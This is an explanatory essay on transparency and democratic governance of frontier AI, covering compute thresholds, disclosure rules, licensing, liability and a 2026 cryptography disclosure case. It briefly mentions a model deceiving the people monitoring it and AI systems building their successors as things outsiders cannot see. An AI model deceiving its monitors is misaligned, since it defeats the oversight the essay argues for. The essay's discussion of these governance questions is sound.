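# Transparency and democratic governance of frontier AI, and the claim that it is effectively unregulated

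## What transparency, democratic governance and "unregulated" mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time. The few companies that build these models know a great deal about them that the public and governments do not. Transparency here means that the companies disclose some of that knowledge. Democratic governance means that institutions accountable to the public, such as legislatures, regulators, courts and citizens' bodies, have some control over what the companies do. People who want more of both often say that the technology is "effectively unregulated". That phrase has at least three meanings, and each needs different evidence.

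### Frontier models and their developers

A frontier model is a kind of foundation model, which a developer trains on broad data and users can then adapt to many tasks. Writers on policy use the word "frontier" in two ways. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use it for the most capable foundation models. Their examples from March 2025 came from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They chose "could" because they wanted duties to begin before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They also conceded that their definition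 was too imprecise for a regulation. Capability is easier to observe than potential danger, and legislatures have mostly used a measure that is easier still, the amount of computation that went into training.

A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that the United States has five to ten of them and that a system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Some laws add duties for "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above a set threshold.

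### What a developer knows and outsiders do not

Developers know more about how they trained their models than they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosures. It found them most opaque about where their training data came from, whom they paid for it, how much computation they used, how people use the models after release and what effects that use has. Companies publish test results more readily, but often with too little detail about the method for an outsider to repeat the test. No company in the index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. This matters because a model can score well on questions that were in its training data without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

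Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, is harder still to see. Staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests, and may give them access to company code or the ability to launch new training runs. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that outsiders can learn about a released product from users, researchers and journalists, but learn about internal use only if the company chooses to disclose it. Internal use can also begin long before release, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Companies use these internal models to help build the next ones, an early form of recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems). So a decision that no outsider saw can affect what the public gets a year later, and how soon.

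There are also incidents, such as when someone steals a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) or a model deceives the people monitoring it. Outsiders learn of most such things only if the developer or an employee tells them.

Bommasani and colleagues stress that developers do not fully understand the technology either, especially its risks, so the developer's advantage has limits. They want outside testing as well as publication, partly because a disclosure rule cannot produce knowledge that nobody has.

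### Compute thresholds

A law for frontier models needs a line between them and everything else. Most legislatures have drawn it with a compute threshold: an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which the law applies. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A rule of thumb gives the total for a language model:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

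A token is a word or part of a word. The six comes from the way training works. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. (Some models use only part of their parameters on any one token; for those, only the active part counts.)

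Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is just over the 10^26 threshold in US state laws. The European Union's threshold is 10^25, which the same model would cross after training on about 3.3 trillion tokens.

With 30 trillion tokens the total would be 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the state laws' threshold, but the model might still be covered. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). If the developer used another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on those, the total would reach 1.05 × 10^26. An addition of that size is realistic. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates in 2025 that such later training took 10 to 20 percent of the total, and many observers expected the share to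 rise.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts and so learn early whether a law will cover it, which is much of the appeal. Outsiders usually have to estimate the result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, works from parameter counts and dataset sizes, or from the number of chips and how long they ran, and uses test scores where a company discloses neither. Regulators are little better placed, because the existing rules rely on figures that companies report about themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical means of checking them.

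A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. The first is that it covers too many models as the frontier advances. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and over 200 by 2030. Most of the later models would be well behind the frontier at the time of their release.

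It also comes to cover too little, because developers find ways to get more from less training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of training runs partly to a lack of chips and partly to researchers finding ways to improve performance with less training. One way is to use more inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that o3-mini crossed 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example in which a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that works longer on each answer. None of the thresholds Ansari reviewed includes that extra computation.

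Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute should never be the only test, though it can serve as an easy first filter. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather apply rules to companies than to models, for example based on yearly spending on AI research. The two positions are closer than they seem, because spending on AI research is more specific than the generic measures of company size that the California report warns against. Those measures, such as headcount, would have missed small but influential developers like DeepSeek. California has kept its compute threshold for now, but officials will review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

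### Who receives the information

Two disclosure rules can cover the same facts and do very different work, depending on who gets to read them.

The widest audience is the public, which developers usually inform through two kinds of document. A safety framework describes how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A transparency report, also called a model card or system card, is released with a model and covers its capabilities, limits, tests and safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues argue that publication should often take priority, because citizens, journalists and academics tend to notice technological harms first and governments have few people to look for them. But some facts would help a thief or an attacker, and others are trade secrets. Publication rules therefore allow redactions, though readers cannot easily tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient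 for the developer.

Companies can disclose more to a government agency than to the public because the agency can keep the information confidential. Under SB 53, reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the Legislature exempted both from the state's public records law. This gives more information to people who can act on it, but voters have to trust that somebody reads the reports.

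Vetted outside testers may get access to the model itself before release, which neither of these audiences normally gets. The value of their findings depends on the terms of that access. Bommasani and colleagues ask how long testers had, how deep their access was, whether the developer paid them and whether it restricted what they could reveal. Uninvited researchers face another obstacle, because companies' terms of service often forbid safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a legal safe harbor for such work.

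Releasing a model's weights is different from all three kinds of transparency, though people often confuse them. Open weights let anyone run and inspect a model, but a developer can release them without explaining how it made the model. Wan and colleagues rated DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, as relatively opaque.

### From publication to the power to halt

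Disclosure alone doesn't give anyone control. A company could publish everything and still be accountable to no one, and an agency could have great power over companies without telling the public the reasons for its decisions. Bommasani and colleagues treat transparency as a means to accountability, and they take seriously the critics who speak of "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change. The instruments below are ordered roughly from least to most restrictive for developers.

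| Instrument | What the developer does or accepts |
|---|---|
| Publication | Publishes a safety framework and transparency reports |
| Incident reporting | Tells an authority about defined dangerous events involving a model |
| Whistleblower protection | Does not silence or punish employees who report dangers or breaches of the law |
| Third-party audit | Lets an outside body check whether it follows its framework and the law |
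| Pre-deployment evaluation | Tests a model before release, or lets a government body or outside tester do so |
| Licensing | Waits for an authority's permission before training, using or releasing a model |
| Power to halt | Stops training, using or offering a model when an authority orders it |

The biggest step on this scale is the one up to licensing. Even if an auditor reports that a company broke its own rules, or an evaluator finds a dangerous capability, the company may still release the model unless a law attaches a consequence to the finding. When the developer needs a license, or someone else has the power to halt the release, the developer no longer makes the decision alone.

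The order is only rough, because each instrument can be weak or strong. A duty to publish that carries heavy fines may constrain a company more than a voluntary evaluation that it can end at will. Anderljung and colleagues describe ways to apply safety standards that range from voluntary certification to licensing. Between these is enforcement by an authority that can publicly name offenders, fine them or bar them from the market. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches appear inadequate, and in 2023 they worried that it would overburden developers of the models then available.

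They also separated a license to develop a model from the more familiar license to release one, as with medicines. They argued for licensing development because a thief can take a model before release, companies often use models internally and try them out on a smaller scale before releasing them widely, and a company may never intend to release some models widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international agreements, separates compute thresholds above which training would need a license or monitoring from those above which it would be illegal. Among the four proposals that give figures, the threshold for a ban ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

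Liability is separate from this scale because it works after the harm. A court orders a developer to pay for an injury, and the prospect of paying gives the developer a reason to take care beforehand. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) includes whether to prevent harm or respond to it among seven design choices for lawmakers. Liability doesn't require a regulator to predict what will go wrong, but it can do little about a disaster whose cost exceeds everything the company owns. Victims also have to prove what happened, often from records that only the developer holds. Disclosure helps because a published safety framework gives a court something to measure the developer's conduct against.

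### Three readings of "effectively unregulated"

Taken literally, "unregulated" means that no law applies to frontier AI, so a single applicable law would refute the claim. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that identity fraud is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses, and Curl and Rozenshtein count almost 150 AI laws that US states enacted in 2025, out of more than 1,200 bills. Probably few people who use the word mean it literally, but the literal claim is the easiest for opponents to answer.

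A narrower reading is that no law is aimed at frontier development itself, meaning the training, testing, securing and internal use of the most capable models. Laws on deepfakes or biased hiring software would not disprove this claim. Whether it is true depends on the place and the date. *AI Behind Closed Doors* stated in April 2025 that there was no governance of internal deployment. That September, California enacted SB 53, which explicitly covers internal use. Brookings describes the law as an attempt, in the absence of federal rules, to turn years of voluntary commitments into duties the state can enforce. On that account, the claim could be false in California but still true at the federal level.

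In the remaining sense of "unregulated," such laws exist but do not change what developers do. Kwon and Casper give some reasons to suspect this. The California and New York laws apply to models that a company uses "extensively" internally but do not define the word, and neither provides a way to independently verify what the company reports. Bommasani and colleagues describe an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, which led to "widespread null compliance."

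Suspicion of this kind needs evidence about how companies behave, which the text of a statute cannot supply. Even good evidence will be hard to interpret, because the California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 required it. Such a law may change almost nothing in its first year but matter a great deal later, if a company wants to stop publishing and the law prevents it.

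## The arguments for disclosure and democratic control, and the objections

Developers already disclose some things voluntarily, so anyone who wants to compel disclosure has to explain why that is not enough. Six arguments are common. Some support only disclosure, while others, if sound, support giving public institutions a say in what the companies build.

### What the public and its governments need to know

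The argument from information asymmetry appeals to people who agree on little else:

1. Good decisions about frontier AI, including a decision to leave it alone, require knowledge of what the models can do and how they fail.
2. Developers hold most of that knowledge and have commercial reasons to keep it to themselves.
3. So a public that wants to decide well has to make developers disclose some of it.

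Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, both argue that democratic control of AI requires disclosure, though they disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they noted that the frontier companies all say they want democratic deliberation to set AI policy. They wrote that this is impossible if the public and even many experts have no idea what the companies are building, and that such ignorance could lead to harmful laws, or to no law where one was needed.

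Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains why AI is harder for outside researchers to evaluate than most technologies. They can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and use published science to predict how it will behave, but they cannot rebuild the largest AI models in a university laboratory, and no science yet predicts what such models will do.

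Kwon (2025), in *Democracy in the Dark*, argues that companies also have a reason to want disclosure, because secrecy leads to backlash. Kwon's example is the 2008 financial crisis. Opaque mortgage securities helped cause it, and it led to reforms that many in finance thought too strict. This is only one example, and the size of the crisis probably did more than the secrecy to bring about the reforms.

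Disclosure does less where the developers don't know the answer either. Bommasani and colleagues take up what an international report by 96 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capability may leave it no time to prepare. The California report's answer, "trust but verify", amounts to this:

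1. Governments have to choose policies before they know how large the risks are.
2. Rules that produce evidence cost little if the risks turn out to be small and are worth a lot if they turn out to be large.
3. Developers know the most about their models, but they have a stake in what others believe about them.
4. So governments should start with rules that produce evidence, and outsiders should check what developers report.

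The evidence changed while Bommasani and colleagues were revising their draft between March and June 2025. In documents the companies chose to publish, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic reported that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

The premise most open to dispute is that such rules are useful and impose little burden. People who expect a sudden jump in capability think the reports may arrive too late, and they want controls that apply before training. Others think the risks are remote and object to even a small burden. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people already accept from older tools such as search engines.

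### Who bears the risk and who decides

The remaining arguments would apply even if developers understood their models perfectly. One starts from consent:

1. People should have a say in whether a company exposes them to a serious risk.
2. The worst harms from a frontier model, such as a pandemic that someone caused with its help, would reach people who never used it.
3. Those people cannot avoid the risk individually.
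4. So institutions that represent them should have a say on their behalf.

Bommasani and colleagues point out that a driver can wear a seat belt, but nobody can opt out of AI's society-wide effects once companies have deployed it widely. This is an argument for more than disclosure, because a warning is of little use to people who can't act on it. But nearly every industry imposes some risk on strangers, and the same strangers may benefit from a new medicine that AI helped to find. The argument is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the risk is severe, which raises the evidence dilemma again.

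A few companies control AI systems on which economies and governments increasingly depend, and people cannot check power that they cannot see. This worry about concentrated power applies even if every model works as its developer intended. Ball and Kokotajlo imagine a system of world-changing capability known only to its developer and perhaps the top of the US government. They call this situation inconsistent with a republican form of government. Confidential reporting to officials would not solve this problem and could make it worse.

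The argument from legitimacy is that decisions that reshape a society need authority from its members, so a public institution has to make or approve them. On this view, a company's executives lack that authority even if they judge the risks better than any legislature could, because nobody elected them and the people they affect cannot remove them. This doesn't settle how strict the rules should be, since a legislature that understands the technology and chooses to leave the companies alone has also exercised its authority.

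In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever cede decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some people inside Anthropic believed sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

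Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied the same day that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI and called the suggestion "absurd". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the topic.

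Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it do particular jobs. His examples in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He thought more autonomy in such work was often desirable and would save many lives. But he said it might make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

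None of the three executives defended government by AI. But in AI research, governing is hard to separate from doing a job, because whoever builds the next model shapes what everyone else will live with. Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code in September.

### Why voluntary disclosure stops short

Some economic theory suggests that disclosure laws are unnecessary. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, sellers voluntarily reveal the quality of their goods because buyers assume that silence means low quality.

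Take three firms whose safety quality is 90, 50 and 10 on a scale of 100. Buyers know that there is one firm of each quality, but not which is which, and they will pay more for safety. If all three stay silent, buyers treat each one as average:

(90 + 50 + 10) / 3 = 50

The firm at 90 therefore gains by publishing proof of its quality. Once it does, buyers know that the other two firms average 30, so the firm at 50 gains by publishing too. Buyers can then work out the quality of the firm at 10 whether it publishes or not, so they learn all three qualities without a law requiring disclosure.

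This works only if proof is free and believable, firms know their own quality, and buyers care about it. Each of these conditions fails at least in part for frontier AI.

If publishing helps rivals and makes a firm lose 25 points, the firm at 90 still publishes, because it keeps 65, more than the 50 that buyers would assign it if no firm published. The firm at 50 would keep only 25, less than the 30 that buyers now assign to a silent firm. It therefore stays silent, and buyers still treat the firm at 10 as a 30. If the loss were above 40 points, even the best firm would stay silent.

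Firms may also not know how safe their models are, because the science of testing is immature. Suppose there are six firms, two of each quality, and only one of each pair has tested its models. Buyers can't tell which firms have tested. The tested firms at 90 and 50 publish. The silent group then consists of three untested firms and the tested firm at 10:

(90 + 50 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 40

The firm that knows it is a 10 now passes for a 40, because buyers cannot distinguish it from firms that never looked.

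Buyers also have to be able to believe what firms disclose. If the firm at 10 can claim to be at 90 and nobody can check, buyers will ignore all such claims and go back to assuming 50. Wan and colleagues found that outsiders often cannot check the test results that developers publish.

Finally, customers may care more about what a model can do than about harm to strangers. If they will pay for only a tenth of the difference in safety, the best firm's gain from being the first to publish falls from 40 points to 4, and a small cost is enough to stop it from publishing.

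The theory still partly explains what has happened. Developers have volunteered safety frameworks and favorable test results but have said little about training data and computation, roughly as one would expect if some disclosures cost more than others. A legal duty can require developers to disclose what they now withhold, and outside checks can make their claims believable, but only liability or some form of public control can give customers a reason to pay for the safety of strangers.

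Competition may also wear down promises that companies have already made:

1. Safety testing and disclosure take time and money.
2. A company that cuts back on them can release its models sooner.
3. Investors and customers reward early release, and no outsider can enforce a voluntary promise.
4. So companies will tend to weaken their promises as competition grows, unless the law binds all of them.

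Bommasani and colleagues think disclosure with outside verification can reverse this and produce a "race to the top", because everyone would see which companies had fallen behind. They also expect careful companies to face less litigation. But disclosure would produce that race only if customers punished the companies that fell behind, or if regulators or courts did so where customers didn't.

### Four early designs

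In July 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of frontier models. Before deploying such a model in a country, a developer would tell the government, in confidence, how large the model was, what data went into it, how the developer had tested it and what risks the developer knew about. The developer would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could stop its use quickly by suspending the registration. Hadfield wants the registry's staff to build the expertise that any later regulator would need.

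*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing different information with different recipients. Only governments would learn about upcoming training runs and training methods. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and reports of accidents and near misses. A developer would receive such information from others only if it contributed its own, which would give companies a reason to join even without a legal duty. Kolt and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google DeepMind, admit that their categories overlap, since a better way of making a model follow its developer's intentions is both a safety measure and a commercial advantage.

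In 2024, Ball and Kokotajlo proposed that AI companies disclose more to the public. A company would announce a major new capability when it first observed it, even if the model was still in development. It would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow, which Ball and Kokotajlo consider a matter of "basic democratic rights". It would also publish its safety cases, which are its reasons for thinking a model will not cause a catastrophe, with redactions where necessary. No regulator would have to approve these. Finally, whistleblowers would have legal protection.

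The *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, which the AI developer Anthropic published in 2025, would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, name an officer responsible for it and release a system card with each new model. A company could redact trade secrets and security details if it briefly justified each omission. A false statement about compliance would be illegal, and an attorney general could seek civil penalties, but a company would have 30 days to correct a violation. The proposal does not require outside audits or incident reports to an authority. Its list of catastrophic risks covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and harmful autonomous behavior by models, but not cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help.

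### Objections and replies

Companies often object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues reply that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can give more sensitive facts to the government alone. Ball and Kokotajlo would have companies disclose only that they had reached a capability, not how, and a government body could make the announcement without naming the company. This protects a company's methods well but its lead less well, since a rival who learns that something is possible knows where to direct its own research.

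Disclosure laws also face a constitutional objection in the United States, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. According to Bommasani and colleagues, courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure duty when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty is not too burdensome. A duty to report the date of an incident or the amount of training compute should easily meet that test. A duty to state how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe would be harder to defend, because experts disagree about the likelihood. This favors laws that make a company publish its own framework over laws that make it endorse the government's view of the danger.

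Disclosure can also become box-ticking. A company could comply fully by writing a vague framework and following it. Bommasani and colleagues hope that clear standards, and scrutiny by journalists and academics, will prevent this. Anthropic's proposal would punish a company for misrepresenting whether it followed its framework, but not for having a weak one. The objection stands unless someone has the authority to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

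A related objection is that most people can do nothing with a technical report. But one competent journalist who reads it can alert millions, and Kwon wants companies to add plain-language summaries for lawmakers and the public. Preparing governments to use the reports is harder. Kolt and colleagues say an agency receiving them would need secure systems, technical skill, independence and the legal authority to respond, and that governments will take considerable time to develop this combination. A reporting law passed before the agency has any staff could still be useful later, but it probably won't achieve much in the meantime.

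Legislatures may be too slow or too ill-informed to control the technology. Kolt and colleagues point out that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models. Such ignorance is partly a result of secrecy, which is a reason for more disclosure, but even a well-informed legislature can take years to pass a bill. Lawmakers can reduce the delay by letting an agency update technical details, though this gives more power to unelected officials, whom the industry may come to influence too heavily.

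### When publication is dangerous: the cryptography findings

Some information could do harm if a developer published it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend the usual practice in computer security, where whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before publishing the details. A case that came to light in December 2026 does not fit this practice well.

Cryptography protects payments, private messages and much else on the internet by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that at least three AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) had privately told the US government about unexpectedly fast progress on this mathematics. The talks had gone on since the summer and involved the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government,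 and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

On December 2 the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and cited private disclosures from AI companies. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

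When a weakness is in mathematics that many systems share, no single owner can issue a fix, as one usually can for an ordinary software flaw. Everyone who relies on that mathematics has to replace it, and Anthropic and OpenAI expected to finish doing so in their own systems only in the first half of 2027. Most of the internet's users therefore need a warning, and nobody can warn them all without also alerting attackers.

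Partial disclosure also caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Outsiders had to trust the assurance of "no immediate threat" because they could not verify it.

The early proposals would have handled this case differently. Under Kolt and colleagues' plan, both the government and independent experts would have received the evidence. Under Ball and Kokotajlo's rule, the public could have learned months earlier that a model had reached a new capability, if the company's own safety plan counted that capability as major. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would probably have required no announcement, because the models were unreleased and the proposal's list of catastrophic risks did not cover this kind of danger.

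Whether to restrict the research itself is a separate question. VandeHei reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the NSA disputed such accounts. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about disclosing findings but opposes slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

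*Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) makes the case from the perspective of academic cryptographers. By December 8, Anthropic had barred customers from using Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. It expected the safeguards to affect less than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus models, but admitted that they might block some permitted work. That percentage is not very reassuring, because cryptographers are a tiny share of users. Grubbs argues that the engineers who must design replacements for broken cryptography also need these tools, and that restrictions would push research into AI companies, where it would become effectively classified. If so, a measure meant to protect the public would also further concentrate knowledge in those companies.

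The case also bears on government abuse of control. VandeHei reported, without naming sources, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he considered the cooperation on encryption smart. If the report is accurate, the US government already has some control over what companies release, but voters can't see how it uses that control. There are good reasons to keep a code-breaking method secret, but they don't apply to the rules for secrecy itself, because publishing those rules would not help an attacker. The rules cover who may ask for or order a pause, on what grounds, for how long, and who reviews the decision.

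## The claim that AI is effectively unregulated, tested against general and federal US law

Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT who co-founded the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, has said that AI is the only American industry "less regulated than sandwiches". In a July 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he imagines opening a sandwich shop in New York and being forbidden to sell any sandwiches after a health inspector finds 18 rats in the kitchen. Tegmark replies that he will instead release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds, an AI that can make bioweapons for terrorists, and superintelligent robots that he doesn't know how to control. The inspector has to answer, "OK, Max, that's all legal."

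Tegmark wants AI companies to show that a system meets safety standards before they release it, as drug companies must. He calls this an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). Microsoft's president made a similar comparison in October, when he said AI was less regulated than a carton of milk (Dent, 2026, *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk*).

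The best-known reply predates the comparison and came from Alvaro Bedoya, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. Bedoya (2023), in *Early Thoughts on Generative AI*, called the idea that AI is unregulated a "powerful myth" and said it helped the few companies that don't want to comply with the law. He compared them to companies that claimed to be in technology, not taxis or hotels, and then argued that local rules did not apply to them. TechFreedom, a think tank, also called the claim a myth when senators proposed a new AI agency. Two former FTC officials at the AI Now Institute, which wants tighter control of technology companies, agreed that the FTC could act on AI without a new law.

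Bedoya's reply refutes the literal claim that no law applies. It is a weaker answer to Tegmark, because the laws Bedoya lists also apply to sandwich shops. A customer poisoned by a sandwich could sue the shop even in a city with no health inspectors. Tegmark's complaint is that AI companies face no equivalent of the inspections that restaurants face in addition to those laws. Bedoya himself wanted stronger statutes, and he criticized OpenAI for refusing to disclose GPT-4's size, training data and training compute. The size of the regulatory gap depends on what the general laws can do to a company that trains and releases frontier models.

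### What general law does to a developer

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them, but not that anyone lost money. Sayyed (2026), in comments to the agency, lists recent AI cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado. Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, but the FTC said testing showed 53 percent accuracy on general text. None of the four companies trains frontier models. The ban on deception gives developers a reason to describe their safeguards accurately, but also a reason to describe them vaguely or not at all.

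The ban on unfair practices is broader. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC can therefore act before anyone is injured, and the victims need not be the company's customers. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's case against Neovi, whose website had let fraudsters create checks drawn on strangers' bank accounts. The FTC could try a similar case against a developer whose model was easy to use for cyberattacks. It would have to prove that injury was likely and not outweighed by the model's benefits, using evidence held mostly by the developer. Even if the FTC won, it usually could not fine the company for a first violation.

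How the FTC uses these powers also depends on who is in office. The law firm BCLP notes that the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called on the agency to reconsider past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December, the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews.

State attorneys general enforce similar consumer protection laws, many of which allow fines for a first violation. California's allows up to $2,500 for each one. If a court counted one violation per customer, a false safety claim that misled 100,000 Californians could cost a company up to

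100,000 × $2,500 = $250 million

These laws have the same gap as the FTC's, since they mostly punish what a company says to its customers. But attorneys general have other powers, including some over charities, and a nonprofit controls OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Under the terms they negotiated, a safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. This is probably the most influence general law has had on a frontier developer's decisions. That influence depends on OpenAI's unusual structure, though, and the committee doesn't answer to the public.

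Anyone an AI system injures can also sue. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. In a product liability case, the victim can instead show that the product was defective. Bedoya pointed out that neither body of law has an exception for AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue such claims against Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots heavily, killed himself. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

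A near miss gives nobody a claim, and if a criminal used the model to do the harm, the developer can argue that the criminal caused it. The limit on what a company can pay matters most for the largest disasters. Suppose that a company worth $1 trillion is about to release a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $15 trillion of damage:

Expected damage to everyone: 0.001 × $15 trillion = $15 billion
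The most the company can expect to pay: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

A safeguard that removed the danger for $5 billion would be a bargain for society, but the company would lose money by buying it.

Copyright law applies to AI training. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, counted 142 American copyright suits over AI by September, and is a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight of them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Such suits put real pressure on developers over how they obtain their data. But only copyright owners can sue, and a model trained entirely on licensed books could be just as dangerous.

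Rules for particular industries mostly bind whoever uses the AI. A lender that uses an AI system to help reject an applicant has to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires it to give reasons. Employers and landlords have similar duties under civil rights law. As Bedoya warned, a company can rarely defend itself by saying its system was unpredictable or impossible to explain, so banks may demand better documentation from the developers they buy from. A model that nobody has yet used for lending, hiring or medicine is outside all these rules, however capable it is.

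Securities law has become more important for Anthropic since it went public on November 19, 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A listed company has to publish regular financial reports and describe the main risks to its business. It generally has to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Shareholders could also sue if Anthropic said that it followed its safety framework when it did not, and the share price fell when the truth came out. Courts often dismiss such suits when the statement was only a vague aspiration.

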